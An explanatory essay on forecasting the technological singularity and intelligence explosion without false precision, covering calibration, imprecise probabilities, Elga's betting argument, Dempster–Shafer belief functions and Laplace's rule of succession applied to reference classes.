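# Stating the probability of the singularity and other rare, transformative events without false precision

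## What is being forecast, and what false precision is

The technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway acceleration of machine intelligence after which human affairs become hard to predict. It has no close precedent, nobody can test it beforehand, and it would change almost everything. People have still put dates on it since the 1960s. Such forecasts risk false precision, which means stating a probability more exactly than the evidence can support. They also risk being worded so loosely that no outcome could prove them wrong.

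### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow once the first such machine existed. He was less certain that the machine would be built, calling it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. No such machine was built in that period.

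The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent things at ever shorter intervals. He chose the term because he thought all existing models of the world would fail at that point. John von Neumann had already used it in conversation for the accelerating pace of technology in general, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to it.

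The current definition of an intelligence explosion is narrower and easier to measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sharp speed-up of AI progress, caused by AI, that squeezes years of advances into months or less. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks and so enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge the workforce again. Several frictions work against this loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a long training run takes months however capable its designers are.

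Mathematicians use "singularity" in a stricter sense, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets apart from the looser ones. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and let it grow at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a positive constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential, the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, A climbs towards infinity at a definite date, and that date is the singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to get there; they expect the equation to stop fitting first. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without any such date. If dA/dt = A log A, capability grows as a double exponential, which is enormously fast and yet finite at every moment.

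A forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on how the term is defined. The glossary of *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as resulting in exponential growth of AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues require a break with the largely steady progress of recent years. A researcher who expected exponential growth without such a break would answer yes under the first definition and no under the second.

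### Three readings and their probabilities

People use "the singularity" to mean at least three events: AI research speeding itself up, machines surpassing people, or the world becoming unrecognisable. These events warrant different probabilities for the same date.

Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, makes the point with simple arithmetic. He breaks Vinge's story into a chain. Within 100 years people build computers of at least human intelligence (A); those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence (B); the world changes beyond recognition (C). On his account C needs B and B needs A, so

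P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

He thinks a moderate person would put the first two factors between 0.2 and 0.8 and the last between 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying along the chain gives:

| Event within 100 years | All low values | All high values |
|---|---|---|
| Computers of human intelligence | 20% | 80% |
| Those computers also improve themselves rapidly | 4% | 64% |
| The world also becomes unrecognisable | 1.2% | 51% |

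Someone who holds all the low values can therefore say "20%" or "about 1%" when asked about the singularity, and be consistent both times.

The events also need not happen in that order. Chan and colleagues describe research speeding up before machines surpass people generally, but machines could also overtake people slowly, at today's pace, with no explosion. They also acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise treats a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" under separate headings from progress in AI itself.

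A public dispute in the summer of 2026 was largely about which event people meant by "the singularity". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* took the same remark to mean that people can no longer keep up with that improvement. Elon Musk had said the same as Altman days earlier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity in the "foothills" in May. According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been reached, since Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The scientist Gary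 Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term.

In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, considers it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Three weeks earlier, he had co-authored Chan and colleagues' paper, which puts the gains from automated research still below the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion. The two views are consistent only if "the singularity", as Clark uses the term, begins before an intelligence explosion.

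### Four terms

A probability for a one-off event is a subjective probability, or credence. It measures how strongly a person believes the event will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer who is fairly confident that a new rocket's first flight will succeed might have a credence of 0.8.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 30 of 60 earlier first flights succeeded (invented figures), the base rate of success is one half.

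A reference class is the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes the base rate. The engineer could count all first flights, or only those by companies that had already flown other rockets, and the two counts would probably give different rates.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If an engineer is well calibrated, about 80% of the flights she calls 80% likely to succeed do succeed. People are often poorly calibrated. Nielsen cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

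### Why the forecast is hard to test

Calibration is a property of a whole record of forecasts, so one event cannot establish it. If a forecaster gives the singularity a 20% chance of happening by 2040, either outcome is consistent with her forecast, because events with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five.

Testing a small difference between probabilities takes a long record of outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of similar, independent events a 20% chance, and another gives each 23%. More than 700 events have to resolve before a gap of three percentage points is twice the standard error, a common rough test for telling a real difference from luck. Telling 20% from 50% takes only about ten. For singularity forecasts there are not even ten good cases, because the event happens at most once, few comparable forecasts have resolved, and the deadlines are far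 off. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his window closes 37 years after he set it.

People may disagree about whether the singularity has happened even when a forecast's deadline comes. According to Shivam and The Week, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where someone crossing the point of no return notices nothing special. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, seems to come in degrees. Shivam expects it to be easier to judge because a system either does this or does not, but Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version". A forecaster therefore has to choose in advance which point on that scale will count. Chan and colleagues suggest measures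 that would help, including the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace at which algorithms become more efficient.

### Could, may, will probably

Writers on the singularity often slide between three claims of very different strength:

- It could happen: nothing known rules it out.
- It may happen: it is likely enough to matter to what people do now.
- It will probably happen: the chance is over one half by a stated date.

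Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance of happening by 2035 thinks it could happen by then but probably won't. If it doesn't, that doesn't show she was wrong, and she can consistently argue for precautions in the meantime. A sceptic who shows that an explosion by 2035 is unlikely hasn't refuted her, because she already agrees.

Of "could", "may" and "will probably", "could" is the weakest, since it remains true at one in a billion. Readers attach very different numbers to "may", and its use depends on the stakes as well as the odds: a 1% chance of a crash should ground an airliner, though a 1% chance of rain should not stop a picnic. Nielsen thinks a 0.2% chance of a singularity is already close to a serious possibility. I. J. Good made the strongest claim, "will probably", and gave it a date.

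Chan and colleagues claim only that AI progress may radically accelerate. They say preliminary evidence suggests it could, and argue that the stakes are high enough for governments to prepare. Bradley Olson (2026) reported on the paper for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. In one sentence he attributes to them the view that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, under the heading of a reality check, he reports that they call it far from certain. A reader who stopped before that section would come away with a much stronger claim than Chan and colleagues make.

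Vinge deliberately moves from possibility to certainty when he writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. At best, this shows that nobody will choose to stop. It doesn't show how hard the technology is to build or how long building it will take. In the same essay, Vinge allows that the computers of his day might fall ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, in which case the singularity might never come.

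### Two opposite faults

A forecaster who gives a 17.3% chance of a singularity by 2040 is claiming to distinguish 17.3% from 17.4%, which nobody can do. Decimals like these usually come from a calculation. The high values in Nielsen's chain of probabilities multiply to 51.2%, but the inputs are one-digit guesses, and multiplying them doesn't make them more precise. Nielsen sensibly reports a range of roughly 1 to 50 percent.

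A detailed model can create the same false precision. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of how much AI improves with more research effort to calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They state plainly that this requires the returns to research effort to stay at the estimated level and no other bottleneck to emerge. The five-week figure describes what would happen under those conditions and has no probability attached, so quoting it as a forecast leaves the conditions out.

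Even a round number like 20% is falsely precise if the evidence cannot distinguish 5% from 50% and the forecaster doesn't say so. "Impossible" and "certain" are the most precise forecasts, because they mean exactly 0% and 100%. Nielsen finds it hard to take seriously anyone who puts the probability of human-level AI within a century at 1% or 99%, because either figure implies an understanding of minds and computers that he thinks nobody has. He wrote this before 2011, and progress since then may justify more confidence at the upper end, but extreme figures still imply that kind of understanding.

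The opposite fault is making a claim that no outcome could refute. "The singularity may come sooner than people think" is such a claim because it gives no date, no probability, and no criterion for what counts as a singularity. "We are in the singularity" sounds bolder, but it can't be refuted either unless the speaker names a test. Numerical forecasts can have the same fault. A commenter under Nielsen's essay proposed that an honest range might run from 0.0001% to 99%, and added that this amounts to "maybe it will happen, maybe it won't". Such a range may truthfully describe someone's ignorance, but it is too wide for a planner to act on.

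Vinge's forecast gives two definite years, 2005 and 2030, which readers can check. Its probability is vague, because "I'll be surprised" could mean a 30% chance of being wrong or a 2% chance.

### What a low base rate shows

The absence of past singularities makes one improbable now only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones, so it doesn't settle the matter, though some people think it does. Nobody had run a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction until Enrico Fermi's group did so in Chicago on 2 December 1942. That example is chosen with hindsight, and perpetual motion machines, which also had a base rate of zero in 1942, still have one today. A count of precedents doesn't distinguish the two cases because it leaves out the physics, which allows chain reactions and rules out perpetual motion.

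For an intelligence explosion, the corresponding question is whether the feedback loop differs from earlier ones. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, without an explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that AI may contribute far more to its own successors than chips ever did. They cite an Anthropic report that AI systems, with only broad human supervision, completed 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August. The figures are self-reported, and 26% is far from full automation. They are still evidence about a condition that was absent in nearly all the years without a singularity, so a forecaster who starts from a low base rate has to decide how much to adjust the estimate in response.

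## Theory: one number, a range, or a measure of ignorance

A forecaster who has decided how far to move from a low base rate still has to choose how to express her answer. She can give one number, such as 20%, or a range of credences, such as 10% to 40%. Or she can report separately how much evidence favours the event, how much counts against it and how much is missing. Philosophers and risk analysts disagree about which form is best, mainly because they disagree about how to represent ignorance.

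Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to distinguish ignorance from randomness. Someone is about to roll a six-sided die but has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Uncertainty about which face will come up is due to randomness, and risk analysts call it aleatoric. Uncertainty about what is on the three unseen faces is due to ignorance. It is called epistemic, and turning the die over would remove it. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates for catastrophes caused by AI because they have no history of repeated events. The singularity has no such history either, so the same argument applies to it.

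### One number

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, argues that a single number is the right answer even when the forecaster knows very little. He says that experts who doubt people will reach Mars before 2050 might call it "very unlikely", but they would say the same of reaching Pluto, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. They could invent more phrases to distinguish these cases, but everyone would have to agree on what each phrase meant, and percentages distinguish them better. "Unlikely" also covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, for which a space agency might plan differently.

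When people ask how anyone could know such a number, Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. He gives three cases in which the chance of heads is 50%: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unspecified process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into two bins and secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind the number can ask. Similarly, "no" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of good studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied.

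He also argues that good forecasters' numbers are useful. If a well-calibrated team gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who relies on that estimate will do better over the years than one who guesses at random. (Forecasting tournaments have separately tested whether a figure as precise as 17% improves on a rounder one.) The argument is strong when a team has answered hundreds of similar questions, but much weaker for the singularity, because nobody has a track record that would show whose estimate to trust.

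On AI, Alexander says that a person with no knowledge of whether it could destroy the world should say 50%. He thinks that if this sounds absurd, it is because people do know relevant things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. But the 50% rule spreads probability evenly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler that doing so gives different answers depending on how one describes the question. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a project will take between 10 and 40 years. If she treats all durations as equally likely, the chance that it finishes within 20 years is one third. She could instead consider its speed, the fraction of the work done each year, which lies between 1/40 and 1/10. If she treats all speeds as equally likely, the chance is two thirds. Her ignorance gives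 her no reason to prefer either answer.

### How firm the number is

The main objection to a single number is that it looks the same whether it rests on a lot of evidence or a little. Defenders reply that resilience captures this difference. Resilience is how little we should expect the probability to change if the forecaster learned more.

Two credences of 50% can differ greatly in how resilient they are to new evidence. A forecaster who knows nothing about a coin, and so treats every possible bias as equally likely, has a 50% credence in heads. One toss that lands heads raises it to 67%. If she has already seen 100 tosses, half of them heads, her credence is again 50%, but another head raises it only to 50.5%.

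Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends stating both a best guess and how uncertain it is. A forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 should say so, and add that another hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two, or that she estimates its standard error at about 0.1. Replacing the number with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" would throw information away, he argues. On this view, a number is falsely precise when the forecaster doesn't say how uncertain it is, and rounding it doesn't fix that.

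The movements she expects have to balance, or she should have moved already. Suppose she gives an intelligence explosion by 2040 a 20% chance, and expects the next two years of evidence to take her either to 5% or to 50%. She must then think 5% twice as likely as 50%, because

2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 50% = 20%

If she thought them equally likely, her credence today should be 27.5%. If a costly decision would be right at 50% and wrong at 5%, and waiting two years would do little harm, a planner may do better to wait.

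Resilience also depends on what the forecaster imagines learning. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) mentions the question of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. A 50% credence that it was would survive any amount of thinking but would jump to 0 or 1 if a complete register turned up. So a claim that an estimate is resilient is incomplete unless it specifies what kind of new information the estimate would survive. For an intelligence explosion, another hour's thought might change the estimate little, while two more years of figures on how much research AI systems do could change it a great deal.

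Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on a coin of unknown bias. Under ordinary decision theory, resilience can't justify this preference. If both coins have a 50% chance of heads, the expected winnings are equal, however much the two credences differ in resilience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that gave extra weight to resilient probabilities would depart from ordinary decision theory as much as imprecise probability does.

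### A range of credences

The best-known case of this preference comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of single probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than blue and the second implies the opposite. Both choices do fit a person who gives blue a range of probabilities, from 0 to 2/3, and judges each bet by its worst case. Some economists think that people choose this way because they suspect a trick, in which case the choices are little evidence about whether beliefs are single numbers or ranges.

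There is a better argument than the urn for imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a range or set of probabilities. Elga, who rejects the view, illustrates the argument with a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, whether 18%, 54% or 91%, seems arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't single out a number. James Joyce, Isaac Levi and Peter Walley all conclude that a reasonable person would hold a range here, such as 10% to 80%. Mark Kaplan, a philosopher who also supports imprecise probability, calls the demand for an exact number "the sin of false precision".

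The Stanford Encyclopedia describes such a person's mind as a committee. Each member has an exact credence that the evidence permits and revises it in the usual way when new evidence arrives. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and suspends judgement on the rest.

Joyce argues for this by distinguishing the balance of evidence (which side it favours) from its weight (how much there is). The evidence is equally balanced for a well-tested fair coin and an unknown coin, but it has far more weight for the fair coin. A range can show this difference, with exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and anything from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. Joseph Halpern (2006), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, likewise suggests that the worst problem with a single probability may be that it represents ignorance badly. But the width of a range doesn't always reflect weight.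 If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, there is more evidence than before, but the range may be just as wide.

Events without precedent give a further reason for a range, which is that evidence may never override the forecaster's starting point. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

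If two committee members put the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2040 at 5% and 50%, an observation that is ten times likelier when an explosion is coming moves them to 34% and 91%. A second, independent observation of the same strength moves them to 84% and 99%, so their estimates converge. But if everything they see is equally likely either way, they stay at 5% and 50% however much they see. A theory that automated research will soon lead to runaway progress and a theory that bottlenecks will hold it back can both fit the record so far, and another year without an explosion fits both. By contrast, astronomers on a planet that no asteroid has ever hit can still measure the orbit of an approaching one, and each measurement bears directly on the chance of impact.

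"Never" is too strong for AI, I think most forecasters would agree, but the argument does show what kind of evidence to look for.

Rival theories of AI progress usually lead to different predictions about what happens before an intelligence explosion. If progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research, that favours the runaway theory, while a steady pace favours the theory that bottlenecks limit progress.

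Some defenders of ranges add that the range should widen gradually as an event gets further from anything forecasters have had feedback on, because an intuition is only as reliable as the process that trained it. Forecasters have learned from thousands of resolved questions about elections and prices, and from none about superhuman machines. That is a good reason for a wider range, but it doesn't determine how wide the range should be. The ends of a range are exact numbers too, and a forecaster who can't justify saying 45% rather than 46% can hardly justify a range of 10% to 80% rather than 9% to 81%.

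Very wide ranges have another problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Evidence that favours an event by ten to one moves a range of 10% to 80% up to about 53% to 98%. A range of 0% to 100% doesn't move, because some committee member always starts close enough to 0% to stay near it. To learn from such evidence, a forecaster has to rule out some probabilities at the start.

### Elga's two bets

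Elga objects that a person with a range of credences can't choose sensibly. Let H be some claim, such as rain tomorrow, and give the person a credence range of 0.1 to 0.8 for it. A bookmaker offers her two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

She knows in advance that both are coming, she will learn nothing about H in between, and she cares only about money. Whatever happens, taking both bets wins her $5. The expected value of each bet alone depends on her credence:

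| Credence in H | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 0.45 | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 0.8 | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

A person with one exact credence will always take at least one bet, since Bet A is worth taking if her credence is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4. For a person with the range, some committee members favour Bet A and others oppose it, so refusing it seems reasonable, and the same is true of Bet B. She may therefore refuse both and get nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

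Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. The bettor could act as if her credence were the midpoint, 0.45, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to her, which defeats the purpose of having a range. She could narrow her range to 0.6 to 0.8 after refusing Bet A, but then she would have changed her mind about the weather without any new evidence about it. Or she could commit to taking Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B offers the same gains and losses whether or not she has refused Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

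Philosophers have answered Elga in several ways. Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. John Roberts's *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (2013) holds that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness, like the lack of an exact height at which people become tall.

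The most direct reply is that a cautious person who thinks ahead won't refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and several others have made this reply. Anna Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through it using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value. If the person has taken Bet A, she'll take Bet B as well, because the two together guarantee $5, while refusing Bet B leaves a worst case of −$5. If she has refused Bet A, she'll also refuse Bet B, because taking it has a worst case of −$7.50, while refusing it leaves her at zero. She can work this out before the first bet, so she is choosing between $5 and nothing, and she takes both bets.

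Elga, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how this can happen. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. Before you look at the coin, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected value of $2.50. Once you see the claim face up, you know the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1. The bet's expected value is now −$10 in the worst case, so under maximin you refuse it. Before looking, you would therefore rather pay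 a dollar not to look and take the bet, for an expected gain of $1.50, than look and refuse it.

Mahtani has a different objection. The reply works only if the person can predict her own choices, and people with imprecise credences often can't. If a ticket pays $1 when H is true, someone whose credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 will reliably buy it for 5 cents and refuse it at 90 cents, but at 45 cents she may decide on a whim. This describes people fairly well, but an institution can avoid the problem by writing down its rule and following it.

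The dispute continues. Vasco Grilo (2026) sides firmly with Elga in a forum post that recirculated Elga's paper under its original title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. But the dispute matters less to forecasters than the literature suggests. Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence may hold different exact credences, so a report may give a range across reasonable people even if each of them ought to have one number. His bets also show why anyone who does use a range should judge such bets together. Suppose H is an intelligence explosion by 2040, and the bets are two government programmes with the same payoffs in billions. An official who judged each programme alone by its worst case would reject both and give up a certain gain of 5 billion.

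### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn would measure ignorance directly with evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, which replaces one probability with two numbers. Belief is the support that the evidence gives a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the support it gives for the claim being false. On the half-seen die, one of the three visible faces has a star and the other two don't, so the Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who goes only by the visible faces would put the probability at 1/3.

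Belief in a claim and Belief in its denial needn't add up to 1. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, her testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8. The other 20% is the chance that her testimony is worthless, so it doesn't support his innocence.

Lohn writes an expert's whole assessment as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that a catastrophe will occur, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as

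p = C / (C + N)

The best argument for the method is that the same probability can come from two very different opinions. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25, but an expert with the first has all the evidence she needs and considers a catastrophe fairly implausible, while an expert with the second has hardly any evidence and can rule out almost nothing. A government might prepare for the catastrophe in the first case and pay for research in the second.

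The formula needs care, however. In a footnote Lohn says that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. The natural way to apply that is to split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, and this gives different results:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], the die | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
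| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

Lohn's formula in effect divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence, which assumes that the unseen faces of the die resemble the seen ones. That is a reasonable guess after seeing three faces of six, but a poor one when the evidence amounts to 0.004 of the whole, because raising C from 0.001 to 0.003 would double the probability to 0.5. The last row is worse, because the formula treats a catastrophe as certain given modest evidence for it and none against it. The footnote is correct if C and N are the chances of seeing the evidence with and without a coming catastrophe, but then I is not used in the calculation.

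The choice of formula affects one of Lohn's main examples. In a study of disagreement about AI-caused extinction, a sceptical group put the probability at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief of 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Splitting the ignorance evenly instead gives probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.50 for the same triplets, which reduces a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one. Lohn presents the triplets only as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the groups how ignorant they thought they were.

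Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and asks what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%. If all of it counts as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the contradiction between the experts is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest so that it totals 1, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

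| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging instead.

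Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming, and that no rule is always best. When evidence conflicts, Belief and Plausibility may not even be lower and upper limits on the probability. Asking experts for them is still an attempt to put numbers on the unknowable. The answers might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if a source's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of its claims. Lohn mainly wants to communicate risk better, and he recommends that experts still be asked for a probability, but also for how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. Those two questions are useful even to someone who never calculates a triplet. A Belief of 0.001 with a Plausibility of 0.997 is compatible with almost any outcome, so it can't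 replace a forecast that events could prove wrong.

### Four meanings of a range

Forecasters also publish ranges for reasons that have nothing to do with imprecise probability. With invented figures, a range can mean any of these:

- An interval for the date: "There is an 80% chance that it arrives between 2032 and 2070."
- A set of credences: "The chance that it arrives by 2040 is between 10% and 40%, and the evidence doesn't let me choose within that."
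- The spread among experts: "Most of the experts we asked put the chance by 2040 between 10% and 40%."
- The spread among models: "Our models put the chance by 2040 between 10% and 40%."

An interval for the date comes with one exact probability, such as 80%, and over many such forecasts one can check whether about 80% of the events fall inside their intervals. But a forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that the singularity never happens can't give any interval of years an 80% chance, because all the years together have only a 60% chance. If she gives an 80% interval, she has to state that it assumes the singularity happens.

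A set of credences doesn't come with a probability that the true answer lies inside it. Nielsen's range of roughly 1 to 50 percent, for example, is the set of credences he considers reasonable. Reading it as a 90% confidence interval, or taking the middle as his best guess, would add something he didn't assert.

The spread among experts measures their disagreement, which can be small because they have all read the same few papers. Each expert may also be far less sure than the spread suggests. Replacing the spread with an average can produce an opinion that no expert holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two experts who agree that two events are independent. One gives each event a chance of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their estimates gives each event a chance of 1/2 and both together a chance of 5/18. If the events were independent, the chance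 of both would be 1/4, so the averages imply that the events are linked, although both experts think they are not.

The spread among models shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions the modellers chose to vary. In Ord's equation for the growth of AI capability, raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 turns slower-than-exponential growth into growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. Reporting both results shows how much r matters, but assigning them probabilities also requires saying how likely each value of r is.

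## Calculating from precedents: reference classes and base rates

For most events, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened per year. The singularity has never happened, so its base rate is zero, which would make it impossible. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a more sensible number for a record like this. The rule is easy to apply, but the answer depends heavily on which years the forecaster counts.

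### Laplace's rule

Laplace's example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated the daily chance as unknown, which avoids the 100% estimate that comes from dividing sunrises by days. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that this division would give 100% even after three days. Laplace's reasoning also works for an event that has never happened.

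Let p be the unknown chance that the event happens in any one year, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of k years in a row without the event is (1 − p)^k. The average of this over all values of p is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

So the chance of n years without the event is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m such years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that another m years without the event follow the first n, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next m years is whatever remains:

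m/(n + m + 1)

For the ten years from 2026, three ways of counting give:

| Counting from | Years without the event (n) | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The start of AI research, 1956 | 70 | 10/81 = 12% |
| The start of industry | 250 | 10/261 = 4% |
| Early civilisation | 10,000 | 10/10,011 = 0.1% |

The formula is the same in every row, so this hundredfold spread comes entirely from the choice of reference class: years of AI research, years of industrial society or years of settled life.

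A year without a singularity is informative only if a singularity could have happened in it. Nobody in 3000 BC could have automated AI research, so the absence of a singularity that year is very little evidence about the next decade. This favours starting the count late. Davidson also considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, which would raise the ten-year chance to 10/37, or 27%.

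He gives some weight to very early dates, because people have tried to save work since societies began, but he argues that ancient years should count for less because technology changed so slowly. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress reduces the roughly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 to the equivalent of only 139 to 220 modern years. Adding the 70 years since 1956 and applying Laplace's rule gives 3% to 5% for the next decade. The 0.1% in the table depends on counting a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the 2020s.

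### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. His method also applies to an intelligence explosion, but his percentages don't transfer directly, because an intelligence explosion is a different event that could follow AGI quickly, slowly or not at all.

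In 2020, 64 years after the Dartmouth workshop that is usually considered the beginning of AI research, Laplace's rule gave a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson considers this much too high. Applied in 1956, before anyone had tried, the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on counting each year as one attempt, or "trial", which is arbitrary. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of success within the first decade is 83%, and if it lasts a month, 99%.

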